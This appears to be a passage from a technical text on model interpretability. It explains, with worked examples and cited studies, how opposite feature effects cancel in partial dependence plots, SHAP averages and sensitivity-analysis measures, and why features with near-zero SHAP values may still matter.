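The cancellations so far happened within the explanation of a single prediction. A feature can also have a clear effect in almost every case and still disappear when an analyst averages over the cases. The simplest example is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1x_2 ,$$

where $x_2$ is $+1$ in half of the cases and $-1$ in the other half, and $x_1$ is independent of $x_2$ and averages zero. Raising $x_1$ by one raises the output by one when $x_2 = 1$ and lowers it by one when $x_2 = -1$. The average effect is zero, and the cancellation ratio of the individual effects is 1.

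The local scores show the effects of both features here. Neither feature has a main effect, so each gets half of the interaction, and the SHAP value of feature 1 is $0.5$ at $(1, 1)$ and $-0.5$ at $(1, -1)$. These values cancel only when averaged with their signs, so global importance scores usually average absolute values instead.

### Average curves and individual curves

Analysts often summarise a feature's effect with a partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. They give every case in the data the same value of $x_1$, leave the other features as they are, and average the predictions. Repeating this for other values of $x_1$ produces a curve. For $f$ the curve is

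$$\mathbb{E}[f(x_1, X_2)] = \tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12(-x_1) = 0 ,$$

which is a flat line.

The curve plots $v(\{1\})$, which equals the average output plus the main effect of feature 1, as Hiabu and colleagues point out. Since $f$ consists entirely of an interaction, that main effect is zero and the curve is flat.

The flat line also depends on the mix of cases. If a share $p$ of the cases has $x_2 = 1$, the line's slope is $2p - 1$. For the same model, that slope is 0.1 when $p = 0.55$ and 0.6 when $p = 0.8$, although the slope in every individual case is 1 or $-1$.

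A partial dependence plot and a SHAP value can hide different effects. For the earlier function $m$, the partial dependence plot of $x_1$ rises steadily, but the SHAP value of $x_1$ at $(1, -1)$ is zero.

*Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) proposed drawing a separate curve for each case. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve shows the prediction for one case as $x_1$ varies and its other features stay at their observed values. For $f$, the cases with $x_2 = 1$ all give the rising line $x_1$, and the others give the falling line $-x_1$. The two groups of lines cross at zero, and their average is the flat partial dependence plot.

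One of their simulations has the same structure. They drew 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose by 5 per unit of $x_2$ if $x_3$ was at least zero and fell by 5 per unit otherwise, then fitted boosted decision trees. The partial dependence plot suggested that $x_2$ had no meaningful effect, but the ICE curves were roughly straight lines, some rising and others falling.

With real data the curves start at different heights, which makes them harder to read. Centred ICE curves subtract each curve's value at a chosen point, so that all the curves meet there. Derivative ICE curves plot the slopes instead, and the standard deviation of the slopes shows where the effects differ across instances. For $f$ the slopes average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. For a feature with no interactions, the standard deviation would be zero everywhere.

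ICE curves do not show which feature causes the disagreement, so an analyst who colours the curves by a second feature has to guess which one to use. The curves can also pass through combinations of values that never occur in the data, so Goldstein and colleagues mark each case's observed value with a dot.

According to Goldstein and colleagues, Friedman recommended the average curve for features whose effects do not depend too strongly on other features. Many researchers publish the curve without showing that they checked this condition. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in electronic health record research*, a review of medical studies, found partial dependence plots in 15 publications, only two of which also showed ICE curves.

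### A depression trial with a flat average

Goldstein and colleagues also analysed data from 156 patients in a clinical trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the antidepressant paroxetine for depression. They used the treatment and 37 other characteristics to model patients' depression scores after 15 weeks. The partial dependence plot for treatment was flat. A conventional analysis, which assumed the same treatment effect for everyone, had also found no significant difference between the two treatments.

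The centred ICE curves, by contrast, showed that switching from cognitive therapy to paroxetine changed the predicted score by anything from $-3$ to $+3$ points, depending on the patient. Goldstein and colleagues call this range highly clinically significant. In general, the model predicted that married patients would do better with cognitive therapy and unmarried patients with paroxetine.

This is good evidence that the average curve hid opposite effects in the model. It is weaker evidence about patients, because a flexible model with 38 inputs and 156 cases can fit spurious interactions to noise. Goldstein and colleagues therefore simulated 19 data sets in which treatment did not interact with anything, refitted the model to each, and placed the real ICE plot among the 19 simulated ones. They judged the real plot clearly identifiable, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.05. This supports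 some interaction with treatment, but it does not show that marital status is responsible. They also report the model's fit only for the patients it was trained on.

### Average marginal effects

A marginal effect summarises the same kind of change in a single number. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, define it for one case as the change in the prediction when feature $j$ increases by a step $h$ and the other features stay fixed. The average marginal effect over $n$ cases is

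$$\text{AME}_j = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f\bigl(x_j^{(i)} + h,\, x_{-j}^{(i)}\bigr) - f\bigl(x^{(i)}\bigr)\right],$$

where $x_{-j}$ stands for all the features except $j$. For $f$ and a step of one, the terms are $+1$ and $-1$ and the average is zero. Scholbeck and colleagues warn that such cancellation can falsely suggest that a feature has no influence.

Many analysts use the slope at each case instead of a finite step, and slopes can cancel when averaged, even without an interaction. The function $x_1^2$ falls on one side of zero and rises on the other, so its average slope is zero if $x_1$ averages zero. But its partial dependence plot shows an obvious U. Scholbeck and colleagues prefer finite steps, partly because a decision tree's slope is zero almost everywhere. The effects of finite steps can also cancel. With a step of one, the average effect for $x_1^2$ is zero when $x_1$ averages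 $-0.5$.

Their remedy is to report a separate average for each subgroup. To find the subgroups, they fit a regression tree to the individual marginal effects. The tree looks for splits of the data that make effects similar within groups and different between them. For $f$, it would split on $x_2$, giving subgroup averages of $+1$ and $-1$. The software package described in *fmeffects* (2023) automates this search.

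### Finding regions where the effects agree

The same idea works for whole curves. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, split the data so that the ICE curves in each region have similar shapes. For a feature of interest, the method works as follows:

1. Compute every case's ICE curve at a fixed grid of values, and subtract the curve's own mean.
2. At each grid value, add up the squared distances between the curves and their average. The total over all grid values is the heterogeneity.
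3. Try every threshold on every other feature, and compute the heterogeneity separately in the two resulting groups.
4. Keep the split with the smallest combined heterogeneity, then repeat within each group until further splits bring too little improvement.

For $f$, with three grid values, the curves are:

| Value given to $x_1$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curve if $x_2 = 1$ | −1 | 0 | 1 |
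| Curve if $x_2 = -1$ | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Average curve | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each case contributes $1 + 0 + 1 = 2$, so the heterogeneity of 100 cases is 200. Splitting on $x_2$ reduces it to zero, because the curves within each group are then identical.

Herbinger and colleagues prove that this measure depends only on interactions. Centring removes whatever the other features contribute on their own, and subtracting the average curve removes the main effect of $x_1$, which is the same in every curve. Even a strong main effect therefore does not affect the search for interactions.

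REPID finds regions for one feature at a time. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) generalises it with GADGET, which adds up the heterogeneity in the effects of several features and finds one set of regions for all of them. The paper tests GADGET on a function similar to $f$, in which the outcome rises by 3 per unit of $x_1$ if $x_3$ is positive and falls by 3 per unit otherwise. A small neural network trained on 500 cases explained 94% of the variance in new data, but its partial dependence plot for $x_1$ was nearly horizontal. GADGET made one split, at $x_3 = -0.003$, which removed 98.6% of the heterogeneity in the effect of $x_1$.

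That example suits the method because the effect reverses at a single threshold. If $x_2$ in $f$ instead varied evenly between $-1$ and 1, the slope in $x_1$ would change gradually, and a split at zero would remove only 75% of the heterogeneity. Four equal regions would remove about 94%. In real data on Titanic passengers, REPID removed 64% of the heterogeneity in the effect of age on predicted survival, splitting mainly on sex, class and fare.

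Correlated features cause a different problem, because ICE curves then rely on predictions for unrealistic combinations of feature values. When $x_1$ and $x_3$ had a correlation of 0.9, GADGET based on ICE curves chose the right feature for the first split for the neural network in 70% of 30 runs. With accumulated local effects, which average slopes only over cases with similar values of $x_1$, it chose the right feature in every run.

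GADGET can also split on SHAP values, but interactions then have less influence, because SHAP divides them among the features involved. In the example with slopes of 3 and $-3$, the regional SHAP curves were only half as steep as the regional partial dependence curves. In another simulation, where the effect of one feature depended on up to three others, most versions of GADGET split more than once in about 90% of runs, but the version that computed SHAP values once for the whole data set did so in only 10%. Recomputing the values within each region largely solved the problem but required more computation.

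### Newer methods

Recent work builds the regions into the explanation or the model. *GRANITE* (2026) draws the reference from the same region as the explained cases, so it compares each case only with others in its region. This removes disagreement caused by other regions, but it can hide a feature that does not vary within the region, as any narrow reference can.

*Regional Explanations* (2026) groups cases by how much each feature improves the predictions, then turns the groups into regions. This helps find where a feature matters, but is less useful for finding where its effect changes direction. In $f$, leaving out $x_1$ harms the predictions equally whether $x_2$ is $+1$ or $-1$, so importance alone gives no reason to separate the two groups.

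*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) introduces CALM, a prediction model that fits a separate curve for each feature in each region. In a simulated example, the opposite effects of $x_2$ cancelled when averaged over $x_3$. An additive model, which allows only one curve per feature, fitted a nearly flat curve for $x_2$ and explained 53% of the variance. CALM split $x_3$ into four ranges and explained 96%. Cancellation therefore makes an additive model less accurate, whereas a partial dependence plot flattened by cancellation doesn't change the predictions of the model it describes.

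On a data set of bike rentals, CALM's curve for the hour of the day adds 246 rentals at 8 a.m. on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. Across 24 real data sets, CALM was never clearly less accurate than the additive models, but it was less accurate than a model with pairwise interactions on 11 of them. For 71% of the features, five refits on overlapping parts of the data produced the same splits. That figure includes features that were never split, so it probably overstates how stable the regions are.

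*Beyond Global Importance* (2026) measures how much the importance of a model's inputs differs between regions, and finds that the number of regions can also affect the result. An even number splits a distinctive pattern near the centre in two, which makes the differences look smaller, while an odd number can keep the pattern inside one region. The paper describes five regions as a reasonable start but recommends trying several numbers for unfamiliar models.

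### When the average is the right quantity

Averages are justified when a decision applies to everyone alike. If an authority must raise everyone's $x_1$ by the same amount, the average marginal effect is the predicted change per person. If it must instead give everyone the same value of $x_1$, the partial dependence plot is the right guide. A clinic that could offer only one of the two depression treatments would care about the average outcome across its patients, and the flat curve correctly shows that the model predicts no difference in that average.

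The defence fails when the decision can vary from person to person. Suppose a higher output is better and someone can set $x_1$ to $+1$ or $-1$. For $f$, using the same setting for everybody gives an average output of 0, but matching $x_1$ to each person's $x_2$ gives an average of 1. The flat curve doesn't show that the best setting depends on $x_2$.

Even for a decision that applies the same way to everyone, the average holds only for a population with the same mix of cases. If the model is right about marital status, a clinic with mostly married patients should expect a different average from the trial's. An average of zero can also hide harm. Raising $x_1$ by one for everyone leaves the mean of $f$ unchanged, but half of the people lose as much as the other half gain.

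## How do signed and absolute averages change the ranking of features?

To rank features for a whole model, an analyst has to reduce each feature's local scores to one number. The SHAP documentation defines global importance as the mean absolute value of those scores. Analysts can also remove the signs in other ways and at several stages, and the choice can change which feature ranks first.

If feature $i$ has the scores $\phi_i^{(1)}, \dots, \phi_i^{(n)}$ in $n$ cases, the common summaries are

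$$\text{signed mean} = \frac1n\sum_k \phi_i^{(k)}, \qquad \text{mean absolute value} = \frac1n\sum_k \bigl|\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr|,$$

$$\text{root mean square} = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_k \bigl(\phi_i^{(k)}\bigr)^2}, \qquad \text{range} = \max_k \phi_i^{(k)} - \min_k \phi_i^{(k)} .$$

Hiabu and colleagues propose another rule, component-wise importance, which takes absolute values one step earlier. It splits each SHAP value into the main effect and the interaction shares, and adds up their sizes before averaging over the cases:

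$$\frac1n\sum_k \Bigl(\bigl|m_i\bigr| + \frac12\sum_j \bigl|m_{ij}\bigr| + \frac13\sum_{j<l}\bigl|m_{ijl}\bigr| + \dots\Bigr).$$

A model with three features separates these rules:

$$f = x_1 - 2x_1x_2 + 1.2x_3 .$$

Each feature is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, independently of the others. The main effects are $x_1$ for feature 1 and $1.2x_3$ for feature 3, and features 1 and 2 share the interaction $-2x_1x_2$ equally. The SHAP values are therefore

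$$\phi_1 = x_1 - x_1x_2, \qquad \phi_2 = -x_1x_2, \qquad \phi_3 = 1.2x_3 .$$

### Why the signed mean cannot rank features

All three scores average zero, and the same happens in any model with independent features. Averaged over all cases, the kept values in $v(S)$ follow the data just as the drawn values do, and with independent features so do the combinations of the two. The average of $v(S)$ is then the average output, whatever $S$ is. A marginal contribution is the difference between two such quantities, so it averages zero:

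$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[v(S)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}[f] - \mathbb{E}[f] = 0 .$$

Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis*, prove the corresponding result for the conditional value function. It holds even when features are correlated, because the average of a conditional average is always the overall average. They conclude that averaging the local scores is "pointless".

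Interventional SHAP values also average zero when features are correlated, as long as the explained cases serve as the references. Explaining case A against reference B uses the same mixed inputs as explaining B against A, but in reverse order, so every feature's score changes sign. The average includes each pair in both directions, so the scores cancel. For the earlier function $m$ with a correlation of 0.3, for instance, feature 1's contribution averages $-0.6$ when it joins first and $+0.6$ when it joins second.

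Raising $x_3$ always raises $f$, and the average marginal effect of feature 3 is 1.2 per unit. Its signed mean SHAP value is zero only because half of the cases lie above the average and half below, so a zero doesn't mean that a feature has opposite effects in different cases.

In practice, the signed mean often differs slightly from zero because the software compares the explained cases with a sample of references. The mean then measures how that sample differs from the explained cases, so a ranking of features by this mean would mostly reflect sampling error.

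### Signed means in subgroups

Signed means become informative when the explained cases are a group that differs from the reference. The scores in each case add up to the prediction minus the average output, so their means over a group add up to the group's average prediction minus the overall average. In the cases with $x_1 = 1$, the average of $f$ is 1 and the mean scores are 1, 0 and 0, so feature 1 accounts for the whole difference between the group's average and the overall average. The same calculation can explain why a model's average prediction differs between last year's applicants and this year's.

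Opposite scores can still cancel within the group. When $x_1 = 1$, feature 2 scores $-1$ in half of the cases and $+1$ in the other half, so its mean score is zero even though its absolute score is 1 in every case.

A chapter in *The Upper-Rhine Artificial Intelligence Symposium UR-AI 2021* (Schäfer and Quint, 2021) uses signed scores from a subgroup to find the causes of manufacturing faults. Its method, "Top-K SHAP", uses only the cases for which the model is most confident of a fault. In a small demonstration with two features, A had an average SHAP importance of 0.87 and B only 0.03. But in the ten most confident fault predictions, the scores of A added up to $-20.0$ and those of B to $+75.9$. Feature B mattered in very few cases, but they were the ones an engineer would want to investigate. The signs are useful here because the engineer wants to know what pushed the prediction towards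 a fault, and feature A pushed it the other way.

### One model, different winners

For $f$, the rules give these results:

| Rule | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0 | 0 | none |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | feature 3 |
| Root mean square | 1.41 | 1 | 1.2 | feature 1 |
| Range | 4 | 2 | 2.4 | feature 1 |
| Component-wise importance | 2 | 1 | 1.2 | feature 1 |

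Feature 1 loses first place under mean absolute SHAP because its main effect and its share of the interaction cancel whenever $x_2 = 1$, giving it a score of zero in half of the cases. In the other half, the two terms reinforce each other and it scores $2$ or $-2$, so its mean absolute score is 1. Taking absolute values before averaging doesn't undo the cancellation, because the terms have already been added together within each case's score.

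The feature has a substantial effect in those cases. Switching $x_1$ changes the output by 2 if $x_2 = 1$ and by 6 if $x_2 = -1$, for an average of 4. Switching $x_3$ always changes the output by 2.4. By this measure, feature 1 matters more than feature 3, but the usual ranking wrongly places feature 3 above it.

Mean absolute SHAP can overlook an interaction entirely. Replace the coefficient $-2$ with any number $c$. Feature 1 then has an absolute score of $|1 + c/2|$ in half of the cases and $|1 - c/2|$ in the other half, and the average is

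$$\tfrac12\left|1 + \tfrac c2\right| + \tfrac12\left|1 - \tfrac c2\right| = \max\left(1, \tfrac{|c|}{2}\right).$$

The mean absolute score of feature 1 equals 1 for every $c$ between $-2$ and 2, the same as with no interaction. This holds even at $c = -2$, where the interaction contributes four times as much to the variance of the output as the main effect does. The score doesn't change because the interaction lowers the absolute score in half of the cases by as much as it raises it in the other half.

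The root mean square avoids this problem because squaring gives more weight to the cases in which the terms reinforce each other. With independent features the components are uncorrelated, so their mean squares add. For feature 1 the mean square is $1 + c^2/4$, which is 2 when $c = -2$. Individual scores of zero remain zero, but the interaction still affects the ranking.

Two recent works recommend similar measures for other reasons. Enouen and Liu point out that a SHAP value of zero at one input is weak evidence that the feature is irrelevant, just as a function can be zero at one point without being zero everywhere. They suggest checking whether the variance of the SHAP values across the data is positive. Since the signed mean is zero, that variance is the square of the root mean square. *CIMLA* (2023), a method for comparing gene networks, uses the root mean square because it equals the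 absolute value of the feature's coefficient in a linear model with independent, standardised features.

Mean absolute SHAP doesn't have this property, and the difference is large for rare features. Suppose a linear model has a coefficient of 1 on a standardised yes-or-no feature that is present in 1% of cases. The root mean square of the feature's scores is 1, but their mean absolute value is only about 0.2. The mean absolute score measures how far the feature moves a prediction on average, while the root mean square gives more weight to the few predictions that the feature moves a long way.

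### Taking absolute values earlier

Component-wise importance is never smaller than mean absolute SHAP, because the absolute value of a sum never exceeds the sum of the absolute values. The difference between them is the amount that cancels within cases. For feature 1 of $f$, component-wise importance is 2 and mean absolute SHAP is 1, so half of the component-wise total cancels. The two measures are equal for features 2 and 3.

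Hiabu and colleagues tried the idea on a model of

$$x_1 + x_3 + x_2x_3 - 2x_2x_3x_4 .$$

Mean absolute SHAP gave features 1 and 3 nearly equal scores and did not show that they work differently. Reporting the size of each component separately showed that feature 1 had only a main effect, features 2 and 4 had only interactions, and feature 3 had both. The near-tie is easy to reproduce with independent features equal to $+1$ or $-1$. Mean absolute SHAP is then 1 for feature 1 and 1.08 for feature 3, while component-wise importance is 1 for feature 1 and 2.17 for feature 3.

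The rule has drawbacks. Hiabu and colleagues concede that, unlike Shapley-based measures, it doesn't follow from a theoretical requirement. Computing every component exactly is feasible only for models built from low-order pieces, such as shallow trees. The rule also still gives each feature only half of a pairwise interaction, so feature 2 of $f$ stays in last place even though switching $x_2$ always changes the output by 4, considerably more than switching $x_3$ does.

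An analyst can also drop the signs before averaging over references. Against a single reference $r$, feature 1's score is $(x_1 - r_1)(1 - x_2 - r_2)$. Its mean absolute value over all pairs of case and reference is 1.5, compared with 1 for feature 2 and 1.2 for feature 3, so feature 1 is first again. If the analyst also drops the signs before averaging over the feature orders, the values become 2, 2 and 1.2, which puts feature 3 last. These rankings are all for the same model and differ only in the stage at which the analyst drops the signs.

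### The precedent in sensitivity analysis

Engineers and environmental scientists met this problem long before SHAP. They use sensitivity analysis to find which inputs of a simulation drive its output, often when there are dozens of inputs and each run is slow. In *Factorial Sampling Plans for Preliminary Computational Experiments* (1991), the statistician Max Morris proposed a screening method that needs few runs. It starts from a random setting of the inputs and changes them one at a time by a fixed step. Each change gives an elementary effect for that input, which is the marginal effect described earlier divided by the step size. With $d$ inputs, one path takes $d + 1$ runs. After several paths from different starting points, Morris summarised each input by the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of its elementary effects. A large $\sigma$ is a sign of interactions or curvature.

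Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, observed that $\mu$ can be low for an important input because effects of opposite sign cancel. An analyst can catch this by reading $\mu$ and $\sigma$ together, but this is laborious with many inputs and several outputs. They therefore proposed $\mu^*$, the mean of the absolute elementary effects. They also considered squaring the effects, but noted that absolute deviations are more robust.

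One test used a function of 12 inputs that multiplies together terms containing $|4x_i - 2|$. Each term is V-shaped, so raising an input lowers the term on one side of the middle and raises it on the other. For most inputs, the positive and negative effects cancelled, so $\mu$ was about zero. With $\mu^*$, 130 runs were enough to rank the inputs well.

Campolongo and colleagues then applied the method to a model of how dimethyl sulphide, a gas released by ocean plankton, turns into other sulphur compounds in the air. The model had 56 uncertain inputs and five outputs. Inputs with a consistently negative effect had a negative $\mu$, so a signed ranking would also have put them last, even though nothing had cancelled. After 570 runs, they used $\mu^*$ to pick the 14 least influential inputs. A separate analysis confirmed that these accounted for less than 1% of the variance of each output.

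The absolute version has since become common. *A Comparison for Non-Specialists of Workflow Steps and Similarity of Factor Rankings* (2025) gives the same reason for using it. *An Open Reliability Atlas of Sensitivity and Failure Modes* (2026) uses $\mu^*$ to rank seven inputs of a simulator of human physiology.

This lesson applies only partly to SHAP. An elementary effect comes from changing one input in one setting, so $\mu^*$ takes absolute values before any averaging. Mean absolute SHAP is similar, but it takes the absolute value only after averaging over orders and references, so opposite-sign effects that would all add to $\mu^*$ can cancel first.

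### Variance and loss

Other global measures avoid signed scores. Sobol indices, for example, divide up the variance of the output. An input's first-order index is the share due to its main effect, and its total index also includes every interaction involving it. For $f$, the main effects of features 1 and 3 have variances of 1 and 1.44, and the interaction has a variance of 4, for a total of 6.44.

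Kelen and colleagues recommend measuring how much each feature reduces the squared error of the prediction. They replace the value function with the squared distance between the target and $v(S)$, compute the Shapley values of this distance, and average them over the cases. The result is equivalent in expectation to SAGE, a loss-based importance measure. It divides the explained variance of the target among the features. The last row of the table assumes that the target is $f$ itself and gives each feature's share of the total.

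| Measure | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean elementary effect, $\mu$ | 1 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Mean absolute elementary effect, $\mu^*$ | 2 | 2 | 1.2 |
| First-order Sobol index | 0.16 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.22 |
| Loss-based Shapley share | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

Feature 3 ranks first under $\mu$ and the first-order index, which both miss the interaction, and last under the other three measures. Campolongo and colleagues found that $\mu^*$ is a good substitute for the total index for ranking inputs and takes much less computation. The total indices add up to more than 1 because the whole interaction counts toward both feature 1 and feature 2, while the loss-based shares add up to 1.

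Signed averages are meaningful when the attributions are for the model's loss, because a feature that reduces the error has a negative average and one that makes predictions worse has a positive one. Lundberg and colleagues used this to monitor a model that predicts how long hospital procedures take. They deliberately swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the data. The problem was not apparent in the overall error, but the loss contribution of the room 6 feature changed visibly when the swap began. Another feature, atrial fibrillation, at first lowered the loss and later raised it, so an average over the whole period would have combined the two opposite effects.

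Unlike the others, the loss-based measure depends on whether a feature makes predictions more accurate. A feature can move predictions a long way without improving their accuracy, and a loss-based score could miss it. This matters to an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a person's sex.

### Four rankings of the same scores

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, examined what developers lose by relying on mean absolute SHAP alone. They ranked the features of two models by four statistics:

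- the mean absolute value;
- the range;
- the typical range, which is the distance between the 5th and the 95th percentile;
- the share of cases in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute scores.

One model used the Adult data set, drawn from the 1994 US census, to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute attribution but second by range, because a few people had extremely high capital losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute attribution, with a score of 0.73, while weekly working hours scored 0.43. But working hours were among the top three features for 34% of people, and capital gain for only 20%.

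The other model used data from NHANES, a US health survey, to predict the risk of death. Red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only the white cell count had a large typical range. Outliers probably caused the red cell count's large range, while the white cell count mattered for more people.

Okeson and colleagues interviewed ten developers who used such tools, and all ten relied on the mean absolute ranking somewhere in their work. Seven returned for a second study. Each saw a notebook with the usual ranking and plots of the individual scores, then another that added the other three rankings. The interviewer asked them what the model had learned, how they would explain it to an outsider, and how they would begin debugging it.

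Five of the seven participants looked for features whose position differed between the rankings and tried to find out why. One noticed that outliers had put capital gain in the top three. Another found patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is implausibly low and suggested missing or mistyped values. Participants also became less certain that they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. The main complaint was about time, and one participant said it would be easy not to explore the extra rankings under normal work pressure.

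The study can't establish how much the extra rankings help, because it had seven participants, each had one short session, and everyone saw the notebooks in the same order. Participants might have found some of these things just by looking a second time. But the plots in the first notebook already contained the full distribution of scores, and most participants still based their answers on the top few features of the ranking.

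The manufacturing chapter gives a similar example with real data from the sensor maker SICK. The model used about 100 test measurements to predict faults in the next production step. An identification number that worked roughly like a counter ranked first by average SHAP importance. One measurement that indicated a fault when its value was extreme ranked first by maximum SHAP value but didn't reach the top ten by average. The case for that measurement rests on a small number of faults, and the chapter's judgement of which features deserved to rank highly was partly a matter of opinion. Sorting features by maximum absolute value is easy, and the page on SHAP's *heatmap plot* shows how to do it.

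*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) compared explanation methods on five data sets by their normalised mean absolute contributions and found average correlations between 0.91 and 0.93. It cautions that this global agreement doesn't make the local attributions equivalent.

### What absolute values lose

An absolute average doesn't show the direction of a feature's effect. Feature 2 of $f$ has a mean absolute SHAP value of 1, but a higher $x_2$ raises the output when $x_1 = -1$ and lowers it when $x_1 = 1$. *φ-Table* (2025) accounts for such features by using mean absolute SHAP only to select which features to report. It then fits a simpler statistical model to check whether each selected feature has a stable positive or negative relation to the output.

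Campolongo and colleagues recover the direction by reporting $\mu$ beside $\mu^*$, which needs no further model runs. If $\mu^*$ is high and $\mu$ is low, the input has effects of both signs. The cancellation ratio of the elementary effects is $1 - |\mu|/\mu^*$. For $f$, it is 0.5 for feature 1, 1 for feature 2 and 0 for feature 3.

The signed mean SHAP value can't show the direction of a feature's effect, since it is zero for every feature. Analysts instead have to compare the scores with the feature's values, as in the summary plots of Lundberg and colleagues, where each person is a dot coloured by the value of the feature. In their mortality model, such a plot shows that being male raises the predicted risk. It also shows long tails of rare, large effects that are hidden in the bar chart of averages. For feature 1 of $f$, the comparison suggests a positive effect, because the average score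 is 1 when $x_1 = 1$ and $-1$ when $x_1 = -1$. This is correct when $x_2 = -1$ but wrong in the other cases, where raising $x_1$ lowers the output.

Averaging absolute values also makes random error look like importance. Errors in signed scores are positive about as often as negative, so they tend to cancel over many cases, but their absolute values can't cancel. If the true score is zero and the estimate has a normally distributed error with standard deviation $s$, the average absolute estimate is about $0.8s$, however many cases there are.

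This especially affects cancelled features, because their contributions vary so much from one sample to the next. Suppose the software estimates the scores for $f$ in each case from 100 random combinations of feature order and reference. Where $x_2 = 1$, feature 1 has a true score of zero, but its contributions have a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the average absolute estimate is about 0.2. A feature that the function never uses does not have this error, since each of its sampled contributions is exactly zero.

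*Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024) tests whether enough samples have been taken to trust a ranking, and it must handle the same distortion. The absolute value of a normally distributed estimate follows a folded normal distribution, with the negative half reflected onto the positive half. The paper avoids using this distribution by flipping the sign of negative estimates and then treating them as normal. According to the paper, this should make virtually no practical difference for the highest-ranked features. That is reasonable for scores far from zero. Near the bottom of a ranking, where the error may be larger than the score, a different sample can change an estimate's sign as well as its position.

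## Can a feature be dropped when its SHAP value is near zero on every data point?

Features with the lowest mean absolute SHAP values are natural candidates for removal. This mean is zero only if the feature's SHAP value is zero on every data point, which looks like much stronger evidence of irrelevance than a zero at a single input. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list ten recent scientific papers that rely on this average. One used it to choose 4 of 32 variables in a wastewater plant for closer study, and another used it to pick the top 20 of 48 medical measurements. Scientists often mention discarding the remaining features but seldom do so.

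Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that a feature can be safely discarded over a set of inputs if the other features always determine the output there.

### Zero on all the data, yet indispensable

Their counterexample has two features, and the data lie on a ring in the plane. The function varies with feature 1 along the ring, but the SHAP value of feature 1 is zero at every point on it. This happens because the interventional value function combines feature values from different data points, and many of these combinations fall in the hole of the ring or outside it. The function's values there offset its values on the ring.

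Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the function by computer. They divided the plane into a grid and gave the function one value per cell, which makes every SHAP value a weighted sum of the cell values. Then they required the SHAP value of feature 1 to be zero in every cell on the ring, and maximised the difference between the values of two cells with the same $x_2$ but different $x_1$. The same method gave counterexamples on grids as small as three by three.

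A formula can do the same on a three-by-three grid. Take

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - 4x_1x_2^2$$

and suppose the data consist of four equally common points, $(1, 0)$, $(-1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. One of the two features is always zero, so the second term vanishes and the output is simply $x_1$. The SHAP value of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1 = -2x_1x_2^2 ,$$

which is also zero at all four points.

| Input | Share of the data | Output | SHAP value, feature 1 | SHAP value, feature 2 |
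|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1, 0)$ | 1/4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| $(-1, 0)$ | 1/4 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$ | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0, 0)$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ | 0 | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| $(-1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

At $(1, 0)$, feature 1 contributes $-1$ when it joins first, because half of the drawn values of $x_2$ are $1$ or $-1$, and the output for those values is $-3$. It contributes $+1$ when it joins second, so the two contributions average to zero. This is the usual cancellation between a main effect and an interaction share, but here it happens at every data point.

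On this data, feature 2 can be dropped because $x_1$ alone determines the output, yet feature 2 has a mean absolute SHAP value of 0.5 and feature 1 has a value of 0. An analyst who kept only feature 2 could not distinguish $(1, 0)$ from $(-1, 0)$, where the outputs are 1 and $-1$.

If the data fill a region with some area, a real-analytic model cannot produce exact zeros like these, because a SHAP value computed from a finite sample would have to be zero everywhere if it were zero throughout that region. But a smooth model can approximate a function with steps, so its SHAP values can be very close to zero on nearly all the data.

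### Every combination of values

In the table, the dependence on feature 1 shows up at the corners, where there are no data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore look at the extended support, which contains every combination of the values that each feature takes in the data. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ each take the values $-1$, 0 and 1, the extended support is the full grid of nine points. For the ring, the extended support is the square that encloses the ring.

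A feature can provably be discarded over the extended support if and only if its SHAP value is zero at every point of that support. The extended support includes the data, so the feature can then be discarded over the data too.

With two features the proof takes a few lines. The SHAP value of feature 1 is

$$\phi_1 = \tfrac12\bigl[v(\{1\}) + f(x)\bigr] - \tfrac12\bigl[v(\emptyset) + v(\{2\})\bigr].$$

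If it is zero at every combination, then

$$f(x) = v(\emptyset) + v(\{2\}) - v(\{1\}).$$

Averaging both sides over the values of $x_2$, with $x_1$ fixed, turns the left side into $v(\{1\})$ and the right side into a constant minus $v(\{1\})$. So $v(\{1\})$ is constant, and $f$ depends only on $x_2$. The averaging pairs $x_1$ with every value of $x_2$, so SHAP values of zero on the data points alone are not enough.

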